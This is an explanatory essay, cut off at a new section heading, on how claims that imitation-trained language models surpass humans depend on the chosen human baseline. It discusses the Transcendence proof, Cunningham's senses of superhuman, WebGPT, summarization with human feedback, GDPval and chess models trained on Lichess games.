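# Which human baseline a claim of surpassing the training demonstrators is measured against

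## The ceiling claim and the human baselines it can be tested against

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, spends most of its training learning to predict how a text continues. People wrote most of that text. Developers usually add a stage in which the model learns to reproduce answers that people wrote for this purpose. In both stages, the model learns to imitate its demonstrators, meaning the people whose recorded work it is trained on, whether that work is chess games, novels, code or proofs.

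The ceiling claim is that a model trained to predict what people did cannot do better than humans. It seems plausible because training penalises the model for departing from what people did, whether the departure was a blunder or an improvement. Where most people make the same mistake, the model that predicts them best makes it too.

"Better than humans" could mean better than the average contributor to the training data, the strongest contributor, the best expert alive, or all of these people put together. Any of them might have had a minute for the task, or a year. A test score can't confirm or refute the ceiling claim until someone specifies which humans are meant and under which conditions they worked. Published evaluations that announce "superhuman" results are often vague about this.

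### Why an exact imitator scores the average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the intuition into a short proof. Take $k$ demonstrators. Faced with question $x$, demonstrator $i$ gives answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$, so a person who gets a certain sum right nine times in ten puts probability 0.9 on the correct answer. Each question goes to one demonstrator, picked at random with equal chances, and the answer goes into the training data. The data then follow the mixture

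$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k f_i(y\mid x).$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ scores answer $y$ to question $x$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward on question $x$ for someone who answers according to $f$ is $r_x(f)$, and $R(f)$ is the average of $r_x(f)$ over the test questions.

Training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the answer the demonstrator actually gave. With unlimited data, and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the penalty is smallest when the model's distribution $\hat f$ equals the mixture $\bar f$. The rest takes one line:

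$$R(\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y r(x,y)\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k f_i(y\mid x)\Big]=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i).$$

The middle step works because expected reward is linear in the probabilities: it adds up each answer's probability times its reward, so the reward of a mixture is the mixture of the rewards. Sampling from the exact imitator amounts to drawing a demonstrator's name from a hat and letting that person answer. If one of two people gets a question right 90% of the time and the other 50%, the imitator gets it right 70% of the time. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the imitator never beats the best demonstrator, and it ties with the best only if all of them are equally good. This is the paper's Proposition 1. ("Transcendence" is the paper's name for beating the best demonstrator, which the proposition rules out in this setting.)

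So the mathematics implies a stricter limit than the ceiling claim usually does. People who make the claim tend to have the best humans in mind, and an exact imitator falls short of them. It still beats every demonstrator who is worse than average, which is one sense of surpassing the demonstrators.

### What the proof takes for granted

Proposition 1 depends on sampling from the model unchanged, but developers often lower the temperature, which shifts probability towards the model's most likely answers. At temperature zero the model always gives its single most likely answer, which works like a majority vote among the demonstrators. For example, if ten people each get a question right 40% of the time and otherwise scatter over dozens of different wrong answers, a model that imitates the group puts 40% on the right answer and a few percent on each wrong one. It is right 40% of the time when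 sampled unchanged, and every time at temperature zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting an imitator can surpass the best demonstrator only through some such lowering of the temperature, and they found the effect in models that imitate chess players.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows the gap in a cleaner setting. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who each had random false beliefs about the facts they did not know. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled at the ordinary temperature, accuracy stayed close to the experts' own level, as Proposition 1 predicts. The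 improvement depends on the experts' errors being independent. Real people tend to share misconceptions, which a majority vote would not correct.

The proof also assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question. In practice, lawyers write about law and cryptographers about cryptography, so a model that predicts the typical answer to a legal question is mostly predicting lawyers. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives the examples of a model that answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, but questions about astrology like an astrologer. When the people who write most about a subject know least about it, this makes the model worse than the average person on that subject.

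Abreu and colleagues made this exact for two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$. Let $g(a\mid x)$ be the chance that $a$ wrote the answer to question $x$. For an imitator sampled unchanged to beat both of them, it is necessary that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0.$$

Each of the two people must tend to write more on the questions where they are better than the other. In the experiments, experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could bring the model to near-perfect accuracy if there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

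The same linearity limits what unequal writing can achieve. On any single question, the imitator's expected reward is a weighted average of the demonstrators' rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, whatever the weights. An exact imitator, sampled unchanged on questions that the data cover, can therefore at most match whichever demonstrator is best on each question.

That leaves questions the data do not cover, where the model's answer depends on how it generalises. Cunningham gives a small example in which two people's records together contain an answer that neither person knows. Suppose an answer combines three unknown numbers, and the question determines whether each is added or subtracted. Both people have seen that adding all three gives 12. The first has also seen that subtracting the second number instead gives 6, so the second number is 3. The second person has seen that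 subtracting only the third number gives 8, so the third number is 2. If both are subtracted, the answer is 12 − 6 − 4 = 2. Neither person can work that out alone, but a model that fits both records with the right kind of formula gets it exactly.

Abreu and colleagues tested how often language models manage this, using questions that require chaining two facts, one known only to the first expert and the other only to the second. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% correctly, against 20% for a shortcut that guesses from which entities and relations tend to occur together. When the model could write out the intermediate link first, it got more than 60%. So the ability is real, though it was inconsistent in this test, and writing out the link turns the problem back into picking the right expert at each step.

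### Three choices behind a baseline

A baseline is the human performance that a model is compared with. Choosing one means deciding whose performance counts, how to reduce many people's results to one number, and what conditions they work under.

The human baseline may be the demonstrators themselves or people who contributed nothing to the training data. It may also be the best living expert at the task, whether or not the training data includes that expert's work. A model can outperform all of its demonstrators and still lose to that expert if the demonstrators were amateurs.

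For the demonstrators, three ways of summarising matter most. The average demonstrator is the mean of their scores, the best demonstrator is the highest mean score of any one of them, and the best demonstrator per question is the score they would reach if each question went to whichever of them answers it best:

$$\text{average}=\frac1k\sum_i R(f_i),\qquad \text{best}=\max_i R(f_i),\qquad \text{best per question}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_i r_x(f_i)\big].$$

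Each of these three baselines is at least as high as the one before it. The second scores the best single demonstrator on every question, including those someone else answers better, while the third uses the best demonstrator for each question. The two are equal if one person is best at everything, but can be very far apart if everyone has a different speciality. By Proposition 1, the exact imitator scores at the first baseline when everyone answers every question equally often. By the weighted-average argument, it can score as high as the third when people write about what they know.

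A close relative of the third formula is the pooled human score: the share of problems that at least one person or team in a group solved. If $s_i(x)$ is 1 when person $i$ solved problem $x$ and 0 otherwise, the pooled score on $N$ problems is

$$\text{pooled}=\frac1N\sum_x \max_i s_i(x).$$

Pooling counts actual successes, including lucky ones, while the best demonstrator per question baseline counts expected successes. If ten people each have an independent 20% chance of solving each problem, the best demonstrator per question scores 20%, because everyone has the same chance. The expected pooled score is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. A pooled score therefore means little without the size of the pool.

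Any single summary figure also hides how performance varies across questions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a model and a person can have similar accuracy on a benchmark but behave quite differently on individual questions. GPT-4, for instance, counted markedly worse when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, a weakness people don't have.

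A matched expert gets the same time, tools, number of attempts or budget as the model. These conditions are a separate dimension from how skilled the person is. Every human baseline has some conditions attached, and changing them can raise or lower the score. An average demonstrator with a week may well outscore the best living expert with ten minutes. The same *Foundational Challenges* survey gives an example. Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate English sentences into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching material in its prompt. A person may need several weeks to learn to do the same, so the model would presumably beat someone given one afternoon but might not beat someone given two months.

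Test conditions matter even when the baseline is the demonstrators themselves, because a person's recorded answers may not match how that person would perform on a test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, notes in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models) that much of the text online took its writers hours or days, while a model has to predict each next word with a small, fixed amount of computation. His most extreme case is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes, which is enormously harder for large numbers. In the notation of the proof, the writer's $f_i$ is a flawless factoriser. The same writer, given a new product and a pencil, might score zero. Both scores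 are valid measures of "the demonstrator", and a model could easily score between them.

### Cunningham's four senses of "superhuman"

Cunningham proposes four definitions of superhuman performance, which he calls weak, medium, strong and super-strong. He measures error instead of reward, so lower is better. Let $a$ be the true answer to a question, $\hat a_i$ the answer of human $i$ and $\bar a$ the model's answer. The model's error is $\mathbb{E}[(a-\bar a)^2]$, averaged over questions, and each sense requires it to be no larger than a different threshold. (The formulas here use one index throughout and take the minimum over squared errors, which is what the definitions in words require.)

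| Sense | Threshold in words | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | average of the humans' errors | $\frac1k\sum_i\mathbb{E}[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | error of the humans' average answer | $\mathbb{E}[(a-\frac1k\sum_i\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Strong | error of the best human | $\min_i\mathbb{E}[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | error of the best human on each question | $\mathbb{E}[\min_i(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |

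The weak sense of superhuman compares a model with the average demonstrator, the strong sense with the best demonstrator, and the super-strong sense with the best demonstrator on each question. The thresholds allow ties, so an exact imitator sampled without modification is superhuman in the weak sense, because its expected error equals the average human error by the same argument as in Proposition 1.

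Unlike the other two standards, the medium standard compares the model with an answer that perhaps nobody gave. It is never easier to meet than the weak standard, because the error of an average answer cannot exceed the average of the errors, but it can be harder or easier to meet than the strong one. Suppose a tower is 100 metres high and two people guess 90 and 110. Each has a squared error of 100, but their average guess is exactly right, so only a perfect answer meets the medium standard. If they guess 100 and 140 instead, the average guess of 120 has a squared error of 400, while the first person makes no error, so the strong standard is now the one that requires a perfect answer. If either pattern repeats across all the questions on a test, the same standard is harder to meet on the test as a whole.

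Cunningham points out only that pair, but in the first example the average guess also beats super-strong, the top of the scale. With guesses of 90 and 110, the better guess on each question has a squared error of 100, which is worse than the average's. This affects his argument that imitation can easily reach the first three senses by averaging out noise and combining specialists, whereas super-strong performance needs one of three further things: interpolation between what different people know (as in the example with the flipped signs), better prior assumptions than people have, or tacit knowledge, meaning things people can recognise but not put into words or produce on demand. That seems right for errors that people share, but plain averaging is enough for numerical guesses that fall on both sides of the truth. A majority vote is also enough in the example of the ten people who are each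 right 40% of the time, since it gets every question right and the best of them on any question scores only 40%.

The super-strong sense cannot apply to some tasks. For example, if a sentence means what people take it to mean, human judgement defines the right answer to a question about its meaning. A model can then surpass people only by being more consistent than individuals or better informed than amateurs.

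### One score, five verdicts

A small example shows how much the choice of baseline can change a result. A test is half algebra and half history. Demonstrator A scores 90 on algebra and 50 on history, B scores 50 and 90, and C scores 60 on both. Their overall scores are 70, 70 and 60. An expert from outside the training data scores 95 in the full time allowed and 75 in a tenth of that time. A model trained on the work of A, B and C scores 80.

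| Baseline | Human score | Model at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average demonstrator | 66.7 | above |
| Best demonstrator (A or B) | 70 | above |
| Best demonstrator per topic | 90 | below |
| Outside expert, full time | 95 | below |
| Outside expert, a tenth of the time | 75 | above |

The third and fourth rows can be cited for the ceiling claim and the others against it, without anyone misreporting a result. Time should be a separate axis because the expert's two rows come from the same person, who scores above the per-topic champion with full time and well below that champion when rushed. The 90 is only a lower bound on the score from choosing the best demonstrator for each question, since A surely misses some algebra questions that B or C would get right.

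A model can average 80 with different topic scores. A model that scores 80 on each topic falls short of A in algebra and of B in history, but one that scores 95 in algebra and 65 in history beats A in algebra, which is A's speciality.

Exact imitation alone can reach a score of 80. Suppose the three demonstrators wrote equal amounts, A only about algebra, B only about history, and C half and half. Then A wrote two-thirds of the algebra in the training data and C wrote the remaining third. An exact imitator scores $\frac23\cdot 90+\frac13\cdot 60=80$ on algebra and, by symmetry, 80 on history. Had all three written equally about both subjects, the imitator would score 66.7. The demonstrators' abilities and the training method are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how much each demonstrator wrote about each subject.

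### Imitation, selection and reinforcement learning

The ceiling claim is about learning from human work, but few current systems learn only from human work. How a result bears on the claim therefore depends on how the model learned its skill.

Pure imitation means training a model only to predict what the demonstrators did, then sampling from it unchanged. This includes training on answers written for the model. Cunningham points out that this stage changes who the demonstrators are, because the model now leans towards a particular set of paid writers, who may know less about a niche subject than the people who discuss it online. Lowering the temperature is not strictly pure imitation, because it makes the model's likeliest answers even more likely, but it adds no new information about which answers are good.

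Selection, or best-of-$n$, means drawing many outputs from an imitating model and keeping the one that a scorer rates highest. Take the imitator that scores 66.7 and suppose each draw has a two-in-three chance of being right on every question. With a scorer that always recognises a right answer, two draws raise the score to $1-(\frac13)^2$, or 88.9%, and three draws raise it to 96.3%, which is higher than even the outside expert with full time. Only the number of attempts has changed, so a fair comparison would give the humans three attempts and the same scorer. If the imitator scored 66.7 because it always got the same two-thirds of the questions right and the rest wrong, selection would add nothing. Some arguments that searching over a model's outputs stays close to familiar human behaviour rest on the ceiling claim, since they assume that a person might have produced each candidate. Those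 arguments lose a premise if imitators can exceed the relevant people, either on their own or through selection.

Reinforcement learning is further training that rewards a model for its results rather than for resembling the demonstrators. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes the common version, in which the rewards come from people and a model's behaviours are strengthened or weakened according to the preferences of human testers or users. In many systems, people judge only a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions then serve as rewards. Rewards can also come from the task itself, as when a program passes its tests or a game ends in a win. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, combined imitation of human games with rewards for winning. If a system trained this way outplayed everyone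 who ever lived, that would be evidence against a ceiling on models that start from human data, but not against a ceiling on imitation itself.

### Who holds the claim, and about which humans

David Silver, who worked on game-playing systems at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the most prominent recent case for a ceiling in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that imitating humans is enough for competence at many things but, on its own, "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many of the areas that matter. They argue that existing human data cannot contain new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond current human understanding. This compares a model with everything humanity currently knows, a far stricter standard than the best demonstrator. A model could therefore beat all of its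 demonstrators by averaging out their slips without contradicting Silver and Sutton's claim. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their own result is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

The argument is strongest for errors that everyone shares. Silver and Sutton imagine a model trained on the human thought of a thousand years ago, which might have explained physical events in theistic terms. Voting or routing between medieval experts would not have fixed that. The argument is weaker as a general claim about what human data can contain. In Cunningham's example with the flipped signs, the two records together determine an answer that nobody knows, and finding it requires no new experiment. Silver and Sutton's essay does not settle the empirical question of how many theorems are likewise already implied by results that no single mathematician has put together.

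Silver and Sutton also describe a second ceiling, which applies to reinforcement learning. If human experts judge a model's proposals without seeing how they turn out, the model cannot learn strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. The baseline here is the experts' ability to judge proposals, which can differ a lot from a demonstrator's skill. Many people can recognise a persuasive speech without being able to write one, which is the gap that Cunningham's "tacit knowledge" refers to. Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from the environment instead. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking program. Both have since put the idea into practice. Silver co-founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims at superintelligence with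 the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs and was valued at $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and estimates in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

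On the other side, Bowman denies in a section title of his survey that human performance is an upper bound. His reasons are that language models train on far more data than any human sees and that many also get reinforcement learning. The first reason compares the model with a single person, so it doesn't apply when the baseline is a group of people who have read everything between them. The second relies on a training method other than imitation. Bowman also cites the finding that language models are much better than people at predicting the next word of a text, which is true but not very relevant, because no demonstrator was trying to do that. He is right about the claim as he words it, and Silver and Sutton could accept most of what he says.

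*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, answers its title question with "No". The ceiling claim it disputes is that a model can predict human text without any knowledge or skill that people lack, such as knowledge of the next pandemic virus's genome or the ability to prove certain very hard theorems. The post replies that although people typed the text, the whole universe contributed to its content. For example, the internet contains games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any person, and a model that predicted those games perfectly would have to play like Stockfish. This defeats the claim that human-typed text cannot teach superhuman skills, but it does so by adding a demonstrator that isn't human. Such a model would not surpass Stockfish, which is now its best demonstrator. The post explicitly does not claim that any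 real model would learn to play this well.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the most ambitious denial of the ceiling claim. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel suggested that predicting the next word might let a model match people but never surpass them. Sutskever argued that a good enough predictor has to understand what produces people's behaviour, and could then extrapolate to a person with far greater mental ability than anyone who exists. The implied baseline is the best living expert, or something beyond it. When Patel asked where the extra insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. His claim therefore depends on generalisation, the one route to surpassing people that the weighted-average argument leaves open.

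Yudkowsky considers two possible ceilings on the difficulty of predicting internet text, human intelligence and the intelligence of the smartest human who wrote any of it, and rejects both. His conclusion is compatible with Proposition 1, because he is talking about the ability needed to predict people, while the proposition is about the quality of the output when the predictor imitates them. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes that person will make, and who reproduces them when she plays the part. Her performance is as error-prone as the original, even though she herself is not. On this view, a perfect imitator could have abilities far above its demonstrators and still score their average, until a different prompt, a scorer or further training drew those abilities out.

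Real models may not acquire such abilities. One commenter on the post accepted its conclusion but rejected its reasoning, arguing that we can infer very little about what a model with limited computing power will learn from what a training objective would reward. Yudkowsky's list of primes supports the commenter's point, because the objective rewards factoring large numbers, yet he took it as obvious that no GPT would learn to do it.

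## Web answers: a model against the people who wrote its demonstrations

Raters compared answers from WebGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2021, with answers by the contractors whose work it had learned to copy. In most comparisons between a model and people, nobody knows whether those people contributed to the model's training data. WebGPT is very old by current standards, but the comparison is still useful because the people were actual demonstrators and because the researchers measured separately what selection and reinforcement learning added to imitation.

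### How WebGPT learned to answer

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a text-only web browser. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors answered about 6,000 questions by searching with Bing, following links, quoting passages and writing an answer that cited them. GPT-3 then learned to predict the contractors' commands and answers. This stage was pure imitation, apart from a slightly lowered sampling temperature of 0.8.

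Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, mostly written by models, and marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers used about 16,000 of these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts the raters' preferences. In the strongest version of WebGPT, the model trained to imitate the demonstrations answered each question 64 times, browsing afresh each time, and the system submitted the answer that the reward model scored highest. Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of this version because it added little when they were already selecting from many answers.

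### Two win rates and a tie on accuracy

On questions held out from training, raters preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. Nakano and colleagues show error bars of one standard error in their charts but don't give the bars' numerical width or the number of comparisons behind the 56%. If the comparisons were independent, it would take about 270 of them for 56% to be two standard errors above an even split.

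The model did better against Reddit. Raters preferred its answers to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. For this test, the researchers removed the model's citations, since Reddit users seldom give any, and hired new raters, who got minimal instructions. Nakano and colleagues consider the 69% less meaningful than the 56% because many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort answers, and the style of a Reddit answer can reveal that a person wrote it. The top-voted answer is also an awkward baseline because it is better than a typical answer but may have had little competition.

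The preference for WebGPT's answers over its demonstrators' does not seem to come from better factual accuracy, which OpenAI's summary of the project describes as similar for the two. The raters did no research of their own, so they counted a claim as accurate if a reliable reference or common knowledge supported it, and an answer that cited one-sided sources could be judged accurate.

WebGPT also fell below human performance on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions written to trigger common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It sometimes quoted unreliable sources. Its win over the demonstrators on the kind of question they had demonstrated therefore did not carry over to questions designed to mislead.

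### What imitation would have scored alone

A model that imitates its demonstrators exactly, and is sampled without modification, should only tie with them, at 50%. Nakano and colleagues also expect copying to do no better than this, unless the imitator is less noisy than the people it copies.

They don't state how often raters preferred the plain imitator to the demonstrators, but two of their other results allow an estimate. The reward model puts answers on a scale where a lead of $d$ points corresponds to a preference rate of

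$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A 56% preference is a lead of 0.24 points. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitator 68% of the time, a lead of 0.75 points. If leads add up, as the scale assumes, the imitator was about 0.51 points behind the demonstrators, and raters would have preferred its answers to the demonstrators' about 37% of the time.

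That is well below the 50% an exact imitator would get, so GPT-3 had not learned to copy the contractors perfectly. More demonstrations might have helped, since each doubling of their number added about 0.13 points in the researchers' scaling experiments. At that rate, GPT-3 would have needed about fifteen times as many demonstrations to catch up.

Reinforcement learning against the same reward model also seems not to have been enough to beat the demonstrators. Raters preferred the reinforcement-trained model to the imitator 58% of the time, and by the same arithmetic it would have scored about 45% against the demonstrators. OpenAI rightly credits human feedback, which produced the reward model, with getting the model past its demonstrators, but these estimates suggest that feedback was enough only when the model could make many attempts and submit one.

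### Which demonstrators it beat

The 56% is a win over the demonstrators' typical answer rather than the typical demonstrator. A few people may dominate that average, because the five most productive contractors supplied about half of all the data, counting demonstrations and comparisons together.

Nakano and colleagues report no results for individual demonstrators, so their paper does not show how the model did against the best one. The model could have scored 56% overall by beating every demonstrator by the same small margin. But if the five most productive people wrote half of the answers in the test, it could also have scored 56% by losing to them 45 to 55 and beating everyone else 67 to 33.

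But WebGPT's lead is small enough to make a win over the best demonstrator doubtful. On the reward model's scale, anyone whose answers raters prefer to a typical colleague's 56% of the time would be as good as WebGPT. With dozens of contractors involved, at least one was probably that good. Testing the model against the best demonstrator on each question would require several people's answers to the same question.

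The result is even weaker evidence of how the model compares with experts. The contractors usually had a university degree, but they answered questions on whatever subject the forum's users raised. A physicist answering the physics questions and a historian answering the history questions might have done much better.

### Sixty-four attempts against one

The researchers gave demonstrators essentially the same information and available actions as the model, and their instructions stressed nearly the same criteria that the raters applied. The humans had one advantage, because they could remember what they had read, while the model was given only a written summary of its past actions at each step.

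Each demonstrator submitted one answer, after about 15 minutes of work on average, while WebGPT submitted the best of 64. Choosing from 64 answers could be a large advantage. If two writers are equally good, and a perfect judge picks the best of 64 drafts by one to compete with a single draft by the other, the first writer wins 64 times out of 65, because each of the 65 drafts is equally likely to be the best. In practice, WebGPT's selected answers beat its own single answers only 68% of the time. The reward model that selected them was an imperfect judge, and the human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

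With three assumptions, we can roughly estimate what would have happened if the demonstrators had also written several drafts and the reward model had picked one. The first is that leads add up, as before. The second is that draft quality, as far as the reward model can detect it, follows a bell curve. The expected best of $n$ drafts then lies $E_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $E_2\approx0.56$, $E_3\approx0.85$, $E_{10}\approx1.54$ and $E_{64}\approx2.34$. Since the model gained 0.75 points from 64 attempts, one standard deviation is worth about $0.75/2.34=0.32$ points. The third is how much one person's drafts differ from each other, which nobody measured, so the table gives two versions.

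| Drafts per demonstrator | Model preferred, if human drafts vary as much as the model's | Model preferred, if they vary half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as tested) | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 51% | 54% |
| 3 | 49% | 53% |
| 10 | 44% | 50% |
| 64 | 37% | 47% |

The model's lead disappears when people get three drafts each if they are as variable as the model, and about ten if they are half as variable. If both sides get 64 drafts and are equally variable, selection helps them equally, and the result is the same 37% as with one draft each.

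The second version seems more realistic, because a person writing a second draft remembers the first, so the two are likely to be similar. But people can also use a first draft to write a better second one. The calculation leaves out this improvement, which the model's independent attempts did not allow. The demonstrators may also have redrafted their single answer before submitting it.

Whether the model and the human should get the same number of attempts depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing between WebGPT and a contractor doesn't care how many answers the model discarded. At 15 minutes each, 64 human drafts would take 16 hours, and no one would pay for that to get one paragraph. The attempts do matter for the ceiling claim, because the 56% measures an imitator combined with a scorer that picks the best of its 64 answers, and the imitator alone probably lost to the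 demonstrators.

### Summaries that were never written for the raters

A year before WebGPT, another OpenAI team reported a larger win over human writers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. They collected human judgements on pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on those judgements, and then used reinforcement learning to increase the reward. Raters preferred the largest feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 70% of the time.

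Extra attempts can't explain the win this time, because each model wrote one summary per post, at temperature zero. Imitation without feedback did poorly here too. Even at temperature zero, an imitator scored 43% against the human summaries, below the level of the average demonstrator, while the smaller feedback-trained model, a tenth of its size, scored 61%.

Length explains some of the 70% preference. The feedback-trained models learned to write longer summaries, which cover more of the post. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference fell to about 65%.

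Cunningham's more basic objection is that the raters had an explicit rubric, whereas the people who wrote the reference summaries had, as far as he could tell, no incentive to satisfy it. Stiennon and colleagues' description of the task supports him, since they asked how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. A Reddit user adding a summary line to a post about a first date is writing to get advice from readers who can see the whole post. Unlike the user, the model also had thousands of examples of what the raters liked.

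The same paper shows that a reference text can be a weak measure of human skill. For a standard collection of news articles with human-written summaries, the raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human summary. The reference summaries were poor answers to the question the raters were considering, so beating them did not require superhuman ability.

Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect a comparable set of high-quality summaries from people working to their criteria, so there is no equivalent of the 70% measured against such summaries. WebGPT's demonstrators came closer to working to the raters' criteria, since the two groups had similar instructions. The objection is therefore much weaker for the 56% than for the 70%, or for the 69% that WebGPT scored against Reddit users. It still applies to some extent, because the demonstrators read a description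 of the criteria while the reward model learned from 16,000 actual judgements.

### From demonstrators to professionals

Later evaluations have mostly compared models with professionals instead of paid demonstrators. The best-known example is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work products. The professionals who supplied the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. A task might ask for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. For the 220 tasks in the public set, the professionals estimated that their own versions took nearly seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's work with the professional's without being told which was which.

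The best model in the original GDPval paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. Later models have passed 50%, and the top score in updated results is about 74%. The systems tested are commercial models trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and the professionals were not selected as their demonstrators. GDPval therefore compares models with experienced workers, but it does not test whether a model trained only by imitation can surpass its demonstrators.

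GDPval's headline numbers avoid WebGPT's mismatch in attempts. Patwardhan and colleagues drew three deliverables from each model for every task and had three people grade each one, so the score averages the attempts instead of taking the best. In a separate experiment, they let a GPT-5 judge choose among four submissions and added a prompt that told the model to check its formatting. They credit the prompt with a gain of five percentage points. In its description of the benchmark, OpenAI notes that one-shot testing doesn't capture how a model might improve over several drafts. The humans had more opportunity to improve their work, because each task went through an average of about five rounds of expert review, with revisions in between.

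One member of a carefully screened group of professionals produced the single human reference for each GDPval task, and nobody picked it as the best of several professionals' attempts. Across all tasks, the human baseline is therefore closest to the average of an experienced group. It is probably somewhat better than that, because the professionals supplied tasks from their own work. An accountant who has already handled a concert tour's finances has an advantage over an equally skilled accountant seeing the file for the first time. A second professional, given the same written request as the model, might well win less than half the time against the reference. GDPval would need to score such professionals' work to show where the average professional stands.

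The difference in how ties are counted has the opposite effect. WebGPT's 56% counts a tie as half a win, while GDPval's 47.6% counts it as a full win. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, two equally good professionals would each score 55% under GDPval's rule, so 50% would be below parity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties, and that the two can give different impressions of the same model.

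Blinding was also imperfect. Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so some graders could have guessed which deliverable came from a machine. Experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the ratings favored the model's work. About 3% called its work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. A win rate counts such failures the same as any other loss, though they would matter more to a client.

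Some newer uses of these tasks have dropped the human graders or the human reference. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, keeps the professional's deliverable but uses a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as the judge. Three language-model judges agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of comparisons. This shows that their judgments are similar to each other, but they may differ from those of people in the occupation. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time.

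Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. It anchors the scale to another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 points. A model rated 1700 usually beats DeepSeek's, but without a rating for the professionals, the scale does not show whether the model beats them too.

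## Chess and Go: outplaying the people whose games were copied

Online chess players have ratings, so researchers can compare a model trained on their games with all of them on one scale. OpenAI had no such measure for WebGPT's contractors. Zhang and colleagues used chess to look for transcendence, which they define as beating the best demonstrator. They proved that a model that imitates its demonstrators exactly cannot do this if its output distribution is sampled unchanged, so they varied the sampling temperature in their experiment.

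### Three models and their caps

The researchers started from about a billion games played on Lichess, a free chess site, between January and October 2023. They trained three models, one on games by players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, but with only 50 million parameters. They learned to predict the next character in written records of games. These records gave the moves and the result, but not the rules, the players' ratings or the positions of the pieces.

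Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1450 to 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, which in practice means always choosing the most likely move. They passed their caps only at low temperatures, which is consistent with the proof. The model capped at 1500 did not pass its cap.

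Choosing the most likely move amounts to a vote among the demonstrators. In a blog post, Zhang and colleagues imagine a beginner who plays whichever move an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouts loudest. The beginner thereby avoids blunders that each of those players sometimes makes.

The gains are large. A player with a lead of $d$ rating points can expect to score roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

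of the available points, counting a draw as half. A lead of 450 points means 93%, so the model capped at 1000 should win nearly every game against its best demonstrators. The model capped at 1300, with a lead of about 200, should score 76%.

### Which players the chess models beat

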